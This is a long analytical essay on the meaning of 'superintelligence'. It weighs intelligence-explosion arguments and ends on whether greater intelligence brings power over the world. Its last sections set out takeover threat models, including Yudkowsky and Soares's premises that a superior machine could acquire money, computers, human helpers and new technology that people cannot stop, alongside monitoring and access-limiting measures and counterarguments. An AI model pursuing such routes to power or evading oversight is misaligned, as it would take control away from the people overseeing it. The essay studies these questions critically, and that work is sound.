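In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to search for a program by trying them all, giving short programs more time than long ones. If some program can solve a problem, and answers to the problem are easy to check, the search will eventually solve it too. But if the shortest good program is 100 bits long, the search may take around 10³⁰ times as long as running that program. A mind that thought of the program in an afternoon would have a very large advantage, mostly due to cleverness.

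Deutsch also bases his view on people's ability to create new explanations, which he thinks makes them special and has no limit. He may be right, but Turing's proof is about carrying out programs and doesn't show that people can find every explanation. Even if they can, one mind might need eight years to find an explanation that would take another mind eight thousand.

Another reply to the universality argument is that a faster system speeds up every task by the same factor, whereas one with better methods makes some tasks feasible that weren't before. Suppose a computer that takes a million steps a second has to find the shortest round trip through 20 towns. It could check every possible route, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them, so this would take about 1,900 years even at one step per route. A better method, published in 1962, works out the shortest way through each smaller group of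 towns and reuses the results. It takes about *n*² · 2ⁿ steps for *n* towns, which is about seven minutes for 20 towns.

| Task | Original computer | 1,000 times faster | Same speed, better route method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a million numbers | 1 second | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |
| Shortest trip through 20 towns | 1,900 years | 1.9 years | 7 minutes |
| Shortest trip through 25 towns | 9.8 billion years | 9.8 million years | 6 hours |

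(The table counts checking a route as one step, and so is a little kind to the original computer.)

An observer would see the faster computer do the same tasks as the old one sooner, but would notice nothing different about the computer with the better method until it was given a routing problem. Extra speed can also make a task feasible when there is a deadline, and a fast enough computer could solve the 25-town problem by checking every route. But the speed required grows enormously with each extra town, while anyone who learns the better method can use it on the old computer.

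This seems the best defence of quality superintelligence, and it doesn't require thoughts that are impossible for people in principle. Bostrom described such a superintelligence's advantage as holding for all practical purposes, and a problem that takes people ten billion years is out of their reach in that sense.

### The case for "super-equipped"

In 2026, a critic of the word "superintelligence" proposed replacing it with *super-equipped intelligence*. People who predict superintelligence mostly point to faster processing, larger memory, and copies that can share knowledge instantly. The critic argues that these are all better equipment for the same kind of intelligence, just as a vehicle with a larger engine still runs on wheels.

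This is largely right about hardware. *Superintelligence 5* lists Bostrom's reasons for expecting machines to surpass us, including components that run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These are differences in raw capacity. Copying a skilled system many times, or letting copies share memories, spreads accumulated capacity. But Bostrom also says that engineers could easily edit a digital mind and keep the changes that helped. An edit could improve how the mind chooses what to pay attention to without adding speed or memory, and it would be odd to call that improvement equipment.

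To rule out such improvements in kind, the critic defines intelligence as resolving conflicts between information, demands and limited resources, and claims there are exactly eight ways, or modes, of doing this. On this view, once a system uses all eight as well as possible, extra computing can only make it faster or let it handle more.

The list of eight modes is open to doubt. The critic names four responses (reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring and reorganising) and three kinds of constraint (on resources, information and structure), which would make 12 combinations unless some are impossible. The critic admits that the list could be wrong but can't imagine a ninth mode. That is weak evidence that the list is complete, since people might well find it hard to imagine an ability they all lack.

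The argument would fail even if the list were complete. From one note to the next, every melody goes up, goes down or stays the same. These three modes are exhaustive, but Mozart still differed from a bad composer in more than his equipment, because he was better at choosing which mode to use and when. The critic calls using the modes well "optimal calibration", a phrase that could cover nearly everything people mean by cleverness. There may be a best possible calibration, but the argument gives no reason to think it is close to the human level.

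The critic also claims that any real solution can be explained to a person, given enough time and background. On this view, a proof that no other mathematician could follow would be a failure to communicate rather than a sign of superior intelligence.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² are all the same colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. At 25 characters a second, a person would need around 250,000 years to read it. Mathematicians accept it because they understand the much shorter program that checks it, but nobody knows a short reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

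If the critic says that a person could follow the proof given 250,000 years, then "can be explained" becomes as weak as the premise about paper and time. Able students can also learn Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over 350 years, but few of them would conclude that they are as good at mathematics as he is.

The critic's worry about safety doesn't depend on any of this. A machine with an ordinary flaw in its judgment could do great damage if it controlled a power grid and acted within milliseconds. The critic hopes engineers can prevent such failures because we already know them from people. That hope is reasonable for a machine that is only faster, but one with better methods might also fail in new ways.

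### How companies and governments use the word

Large AI companies began to use "superintelligence" to describe their plans in 2025, and the American government adopted the term in 2026, but they don't mean the same thing by it.

| Who | What they call superintelligence | What "super" would have to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, July 2025 | A "personal" assistant that knows its user well and helps with the user's own goals | The user does better with it, mainly through accumulated capacity |
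| Microsoft, November 2025 | A "humanist" AI that serves people, often in a single field such as medicine | Far better performance than experts in that field |
| OpenAI's Sam Altman, August 2025 | A system better at AI research than OpenAI's whole research team, and better at running the company than he is | Better performance than an organisation and its leader |
| The White House, September 2026 | Whatever American law calls "artificial intelligence" | Nothing, since the law makes no comparison with people |

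Of the companies, Meta uses "superintelligence" in the sense furthest from Bostrom's. Meta's version is *personal* because it knows a lot about one user, but a good secretary who has worked for someone for twenty years also knows that person well and helps with their goals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, does expect the technology to become far more capable than a secretary.

In June 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that an AI system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The system had a language model play several doctors with different jobs, such as suggesting diagnoses and challenging them, so it was a small collective as well as a large store of knowledge. The human doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the result doesn't show how far ahead the system would be in an ordinary clinic. Even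 a perfect score in one field would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Altman's standard is more demanding because it compares the system with a team, but a system could meet it in any of Bostrom's three ways. Thousands of copies of a good researcher might beat the team by working in parallel, or one copy might do so by thinking thousands of times faster. Neither would need to have an idea that the team couldn't have had.

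On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described him as trying to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This definition covers systems regardless of how well they perform, including a program that suggests films.

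Trump gave a different reason for the name. "It's superior intelligence," he said, in remarks quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and he called "super" the best and simplest word for it. He didn't say what it was superior to. The official statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is more specific. It compares today's systems with what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was new, and says they far exceed it. It also says they "amplify human ingenuity", which is close to Meta's use, in which the person does better because of the tool.

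On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The promises apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced at the time, so they take effect without anyone having to decide whether a model is superintelligent. This is sensible for a safety agreement because dangerous abilities can appear well before a machine is better than people at nearly everything.

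The legal meaning may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, though only Congress can make it law. Whoever writes the definition will have to decide whether "super" means better than one person, an expert or an organisation, and how many tasks the system must be better at.

In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could face a legal challenge on free-speech grounds. If the rule survived, investors reading a company's accounts couldn't tell from the term alone whether the company had built the kind of machine Bostrom describes or a spam filter. The ambiguity would also affect attempts to restrict the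 technology. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely, and under the definition now in force, that ban would cover new programs for suggesting films.

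## Whether a more intelligent system can keep making itself more intelligent

If a machine could quickly make itself more intelligent, anyone who wanted to ban superintelligence would have little time to act. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued in 1965 that a machine could do this. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and the repeated improvement an *intelligence explosion*.

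### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that nothing stops the designers, human or artificial, from doing what they are able to do. A war or an energy shortage might stop them. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to build the next system, or would prevent others from building it.

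For the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on the method they use. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but they can't produce geniuses by getting better at reproduction. Similarly, copying a brain into a computer more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning process, and Chalmers expected that one of these methods would eventually play a part.

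The third premise rests on what he called the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that any increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. By this thesis, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

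It isn't clear what "10% more intelligent" means. If four generations of machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some test, each gain is 100%. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines would score about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, and the gains would shrink from 15% to 13% to 12%. Chalmers accepted that a change of scale could make his argument fail, and he restricted it to scales on which a large multiple of human intelligence would strike people as far beyond human.

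Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as doing science, that improves along with the first. The second ability might not improve, however. A machine that became a superb programmer could remain poor at making peace, for example, although he thought it might be able to design another machine that was good at it.

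### Methods, hardware and knowledge

Both of the later premises change their meaning with the reading of "more intelligent".

| What makes a machine more intelligent | Second premise | Third premise |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Someone finds a better way for the machine to think on the same hardware | Better thinkers keep finding better ways to think |
| More hardware | Someone buys more chips or faster ones | Faster machines keep designing faster chips, and factories keep making them |
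| More knowledge | The machine learns what people already know | The machine keeps discovering things that help it discover more |

A machine that improves its methods needs no new equipment, so it could go through many rounds of improvement quickly. But methods can reach a point where little improvement is possible. The teacher with a million exam papers got her work down to about 20 million steps by merging piles. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing papers two at a time is guaranteed to finish in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons, so a better method of this kind could save her less than a tenth of those steps. Nobody knows how close AI programs are to a similar limit, or whether thinking in general has one that matters.

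Chalmers didn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so on his terms better hardware could produce only a *speed explosion*. Yudkowsky gave the argument for one in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. However many doublings follow, the total time stays under four years.

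That sum assumes that making a faster chip takes nothing but thought. If a factory also took six months to produce each new chip, no doubling could take less than six months. Speed would still grow exponentially, but it wouldn't shoot up towards infinity in the fourth year. (Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate he had based on hardware trends.)

A machine can easily gain a lot of knowledge at first because people have already written so much down. Once it has learned what they wrote, to keep improving it has to discover things nobody has written down.

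### Two loops

The 2025 post about an imaginary naive genius from the year 600 describes two ways a system could build on its own gains. In one, the system uses what it knows to discover more, and the new knowledge helps it make further discoveries. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did this. Its network first learned from games between human experts. A search guided by the network then found better moves than the network could pick by itself. The program used this search to play against itself, and the network learned from those games, which made it better at guiding later searches.

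Each round added to the program's knowledge of Go but left its search and learning methods unchanged, because DeepMind's programmers had fixed both. In the other loop, the system also improves those methods, so it would learn more from its next thousand games than from its last thousand, even if all the games were equally instructive.

According to the post, a system would probably have to go round the knowledge loop many times before it discovered a fundamentally better way to reason. Even without such a discovery, AI researchers that reasoned no better than the best people might transform the world if very many of them added to a shared stock of knowledge. Go suits the loop unusually well because every game ends in a clear win or loss, whereas a system with a new theory of ageing might wait years to find out whether it was right. The post says that in early 2025 language models couldn't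 yet get far round the loop, because most subjects lack clear feedback and offer too many possibilities to search.

Even with perfect feedback, the knowledge loop can slow down. AlphaZero, which learned chess through such a loop, passed Stockfish after about four hours and improved much less in the next five.

### The arithmetic of repeated gains

Whether either loop leads to an explosion depends partly on how each gain compares with the one before. Ten gains of 50% multiply a system's ability by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If each gain is half the size of the last (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), the system's ability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level, however many gains there are. Chalmers considered a series that starts lower, at 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which would make the system only about 21% more intelligent in total.

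Gains can also shrink forever while their total grows without limit. This happens if the second gain is half of the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth is a quarter of the first, and so on.

| Gains | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 7.6 times | 58 times | 3,325 times | None |
| 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5%... | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 5.1 times | None |
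| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25%... | 2.3 times | 2.4 times | 2.4 times | About 2.4 times |

The system in the middle row would need about 2,600 gains to get as far as ten gains of 50%. Returns can therefore diminish without running out, and improvement without a ceiling can still be too slow to count as an explosion. A sceptic who shows only that returns diminish, or a believer who shows only that there is no ceiling, hasn't yet proved their case.

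The table also leaves out time. If the first 50% gain takes a month and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten gains take 85 years. If each takes half as long as the last, all ten take less than two months.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) introduces both issues with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in such a pile depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, a burst of neutrons dies away. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons grew, doubling every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

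He had that much time only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks that with AI, too, it matters how much further improvement each improvement leads to and how soon, though he doesn't offer the pile as evidence about AI. A machine might rewrite its software in an afternoon, while a new chip factory takes years.

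### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom, in his 2014 book, put the question as an equation:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

He called the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance". The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how the two quantities will change. Suppose a system does all the work on itself, and the effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. If the resistance stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If the resistance also doubles each time, the changes cancel out and the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year. If the resistance halves each time, each doubling of intelligence takes half as long as the last, and the equation gives infinite intelligence by a definite date.

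*Superintelligence 6*, the part of Grace's reading guide on this chapter, summarises how hard Bostrom expected each kind of improvement to be. Improving an AI's algorithms might be easy if engineers had everything else ready and lacked only one key idea. Expanding its knowledge might be easy because it could quickly read what people have written, and improving its hardware might at first only require buying more. He concluded that machines would probably take between minutes and years to go from human level to superintelligence.

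In the guide's 2014 discussion, a participant wondered why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet before reaching the human level. The same doubt applies to hardware, since a project would normally buy useful chips as soon as it could afford them. The doubt now looks well founded. Companies trained language models on enormous amounts of text, using tens of thousands of chips, while the models were still clearly worse than people at most work. They can buy more chips, but they have already used much of what Bostrom thought might be left for a sudden jump.

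Effort is also harder to increase than it sounds. Bostrom expected a big change at what he called *crossover*, the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system itself. Grace illustrates how far away that point can be by supposing that Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. To speed up its own work by close to 10%, Google would have to improve nearly everything its employees do.

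Before crossover, the extra effort has to come mostly from people and money. Grace checked one example, renewable energy. Government research funding rose steeply around 1980, but the technologies improved at much the same rate as before. One example can't show much about AI, but it is a reminder that more spending doesn't necessarily mean more effective effort.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

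The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's view that some AI would probably, within weeks or hours, become far more capable than anything else around. Hanson also expected superintelligence, but thought no single project was likely to get so far ahead of the rest of the world so quickly.

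They could have agreed on what "smarter" means. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage in which Hanson explains it as being better at a wide range of mental tasks "given fixed resources", which is cleverness spread over many tasks. They disagreed about how much of this cleverness is left to find.

Hanson (2011) says in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the main question is the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the *architecture* of thinking, meaning how a mind works whatever it is thinking about. Yudkowsky expected a few deep improvements to make an AI so good at learning that it could begin with almost no knowledge and overtake the world in a few weeks. Hanson expected superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to computing power and to *content*, the many particular things a mind knows and can do. AI Impacts, a research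 group, reports that Hanson thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

Yudkowsky took the gap between people and chimpanzees as a sign that better architecture makes a mind better at everything. He drew the same conclusion from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson replied that people pulled ahead of chimpanzees by passing on knowledge, which brings few benefits until a species can do it well enough. He suggested that test scores might be correlated because people with different talents marry each other, or because some people's brain chemistry is better all round. He also thought chimpanzees can't do even simple jobs in human society because, like most animals, they won't take orders, rather than because they lack intelligence. Many animals that could understand orders still won't take them.

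Hanson's best example against a sudden takeoff is Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and then using those tools to build better ones. His team did this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used any of them. But the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding. Hanson explains that a good tool takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

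Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. No discovery, from farming to computers, has let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change the basic procedures their brains follow. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. He is right that this difference is important, and it makes the history of human inventions a poor guide to what AI will do. But it doesn't show that an AI would find large improvements to make.

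The record of AI systems also doesn't clearly favour either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky most respected the architecture of Eurisko, an early program that looked for new rules of thumb, including rules for finding rules. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, decided that its main problem was a lack of content. He went on to build CYC, a vast store of common-sense knowledge, which as of 2011 still didn't learn fast. Language models get much of their ability from human writing, as Hanson would have expected, and OpenAI's Sam Altman attributed GPT-4's improvement over earlier models to many small changes. But nearly all of these models use the transformer, a fairly simple and very general network design from 2017, which looks more like one of Yudkowsky's deep improvements.

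Hanson summarizes his case in fifteen points in *The Age of Em*, though Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that its sources don't support such confident statements. Even if Hanson is right about content, there could still be an intelligence explosion. A reader of *Debating Yudkowsky* suggested that the first AI to surpass the best human researcher might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights a week, each of them small. Rivals can match small insights more easily than one great secret, so a single project would be less likely to take over, but AI as a whole would be almost as likely to improve very fast.

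### Thorstad's objections and some replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks that fast improvement won't last. He is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach ours, but he objects to the claim that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. On one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad regards such growth as so unusual that believing in it would take extraordinary evidence. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026.

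Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom had suggested that resistance might fall as machines improve, citing the steady improvement of chips and assuming that research effort stayed roughly constant. Since the effort grew 18-fold, Thorstad concludes that resistance was rising.

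These figures don't rule out an explosion, because they describe research done by people. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold. Suppose programs running on those chips had done the research, and their output had grown only as fast as the fifth root of the number of transistors. Their output would still have grown about 20-fold, enough to make up for the harder problems. However, chip research also takes factories, materials and experiments, whose supply didn't grow three-million-fold.

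Thorstad makes that point about bottlenecks in general. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. Fitting that century into four years would require research to go 25 times as fast, so no more than 4% of the work could stay at its present speed. Yudkowsky would answer that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle. If experiments were slow, it might think harder about which ones to run. That would help, but the system would have to find a way around almost every obstacle to leave only 4% of the work at its present speed.

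There are physical and financial limits too. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms wide, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agreed that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

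Thorstad's last general objection is that extra computing power adds less and less intelligence. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Researchers have found that when computing power grows exponentially, chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein-folding predictions improve by steady amounts at best.

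But chess ratings have Chalmers's problem with scales. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead can expect to score a hundred, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. It would be silly to call the player with hundred-to-one odds a hundred times as intelligent, but the rating gap isn't obviously a better measure of how much more intelligent she is. The objection also applies mainly to hardware, since a better method needs no extra computing power.

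Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in ability explained why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed such a machine. If so, even a large gain in general intelligence might do little to improve a system's ability to design its successor.

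Yudkowsky had already offered a longer run of evidence in 2013, when he pointed out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. So improving brains evidently didn't become drastically harder along the way. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", and some of the progress came from culture. Even so, the complaint that the case for continued gains rests on Turing alone is mistaken, because this comparison supports that case too.

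Thorstad argues convincingly against the possibility that a machine becomes a thousand times as intelligent as a person within months, but his objections are less convincing against the possibility that AI makes research several times faster for some years. He allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

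### What AI companies report about their own research

There is now some direct evidence, although much of it comes from companies testing their own models. Anthropic asks its models to make a piece of AI training code run faster. It reports that one model made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and another made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is evidence of better methods, since the faster code does the same training with less computing.

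This result isn't evidence that the later model improved itself. People did much of the work of building that model, with another year's worth of chips and research. Real training code is also harder to speed up than a test program, because engineers have already spent years improving it. Even a 52-fold speedup in one part of a company's research might bring little overall gain. If that part had taken a tenth of the total time, the research as a whole would go only about 1.1 times as fast.

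In September 2026, Anthropic reported running about 30,000 AI agents at once on its main research platform. That is far more than the number of researchers any AI company employs, but an agent may be doing anything from testing an original idea to fixing a typo, and thousands of them may be waiting for the same experiment. The figure shows how much capacity the company can apply to its research, but not how much each agent advances that research.

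A better test is whether research as a whole has sped up. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic said it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. This is also self-reported, and a company could have reasons to play down signs of an explosion. But it fits with how bottlenecks limit progress. Doubling the pace means halving the total time, and no company can do that by speeding up only tasks that together take less than half of it.

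Cunningham and colleagues, writing in the same month, also thought that the feedback from AI to AI research wasn't yet self-sustaining. In terms of Fermi's pile, *k* would still be below 1. Progress could still be very fast. If *k* were 0.5, every improvement people made would lead to half as much again, then a quarter, and so on, doubling the original in total. If *k* were 0.9, the total would be ten times the original, and if it were 0.95, twenty times. An outsider watching *k* rise from 0.5 to 0.95 might well think that an explosion had begun, but the improvements would still die away if people stopped contributing. To tell the difference, a company would have to hold its staff and supply of chips constant for a while and see whether its models kept improving at the same rate.

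## How much power over the world more intelligence brings

Even if AI research sped up until a machine could outthink any person, the machine's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, would still depend on more than its thinking. A prime minister who loses office in an election can reason as well as before, but she can no longer raise taxes or deploy soldiers.

A person who suddenly loses access to her tools and institutions becomes less intelligent if those count as part of a mind's intelligence. In that sense of the word, more intelligence brings more power almost by definition. If only cleverness counts, she is as intelligent as ever, and anyone who thinks a cleverer machine would be powerful has to explain how it would get the means to act. It is easy to use the narrow meaning when arguing that machines will surpass us, then switch to the wide one when arguing that they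 will rule us.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts that, by his definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

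Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this result because it adds up an agent's success over every computable environment, and in nearly all of them Stalin would have had no Communist Party. But for the same reason, we can't infer from a high score how much power an agent has in the environment where it actually lives.

### The case that power comes from accumulated means

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him a great deal of authority and hundreds of millions of people regard it as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat others through ordinary competition, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

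Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of the people who lived between Alice and him, whose knowledge he shares. Banks and instant messages also help him coordinate with strangers.

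If this is right, a machine twice as clever as any person wouldn't get technology twice as good as ours. It could earn a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann didn't reduce it to an afternoon by joining. If the project took 300,000 years of individual work, a machine that did the work of a thousand people would need 300 years to do it alone. (Most of those people were building and running factories, so the figure overstates how much thinking the bomb required. But a machine without factories couldn't have built it at all.)

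Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. AI systems may also lack legal rights, and their wages may go to their owners.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that debates about AI should concern power, which people have gained through knowledge and tools, with little change in their biology. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They consider AI another of these tools and say we should compare it with people who are using it. They see no useful sense in which AI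 is more intelligent than those people.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. But a capable system still has to acquire power before people can lose control to it, and they think people can keep it from acquiring that power by auditing and monitoring it and giving it only the access it needs for a task.

Comparing AI with people who use AI is less reassuring in chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can hardly do better than play the program's moves. They think few important tasks are like this, because few depend on superhuman speed. If many were, people with AI would still be as capable as AI alone, but only by doing what it recommended. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, recalls a spoof paper that asks whether a person standing on a train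 is larger than the train.

Grace is less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor that her argument shows AI is safe. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. If so, AI systems might benefit from the fact that power comes from shared knowledge. She adds that a set of systems only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

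### The case that cleverness finds or builds the means

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. Their argument that a superintelligence would become powerful needs roughly four premises:

1. Humans began without the weapons or machines that now make them powerful, and got them by thinking.
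2. A machine that thinks much better than people could find ways to gain money, computers and human helpers.
3. With those it could develop technology that people haven't thought of.
4. People couldn't stop it, because they wouldn't see what it was doing in time or couldn't match what it had built.

The first premise is true of humanity as a whole, though the process took hundreds of thousands of years and most of the thinkers built on earlier work. It shows that minds can create means that didn't exist before, so a machine without an army need not remain without one, but it doesn't show that one mind could create such means quickly.

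The second premise needs no new science. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, although a human developer was managing its account. A machine could also steal money or earn it by working online. But people would have clever machines to defend their money too. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. A machine gains most from its cleverness if nobody else has anything comparable, so this premise depends on how far one system can get ahead of the rest.

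Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the last two premises with the Aztecs, who had no reason to expect the Spanish soldiers who landed in 1519 to have sticks that killed at a distance. This is a fair warning that we can't list everything a more advanced opponent might do. But Hernán Cortés and his men hadn't invented the gun, and there is no reason to think they were cleverer than the Aztecs. They had the accumulated capacity of Europe. They also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The example fits Grace's and Patel's accounts of power at least as well as it fits the two premises.

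Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that a machine would be dangerous even without new science or secret weapons if it had fast reactions, perfect memory of all public data and an ability to make plans too complex for people. Fast reactions are a raw capacity, and memory of public data is an accumulated one. A reader who replied to Patel's essay also imagined thousands of near-identical copies that combined a great physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. The copies could cooperate without having to win each other's trust, which Patel thinks takes human rulers so much work.

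How much such a machine can gain from better thinking also depends on what Grace calls *headroom*, the room for improvement above human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because people can already play it perfectly. Grace suggests that existing forks may already give us 95% of the value that any fork could. Mental arithmetic has much more headroom, because people can hold only a few digits in mind. For a machine with the goal of steering the world, the headroom in prediction matters most.

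### The limits of prediction

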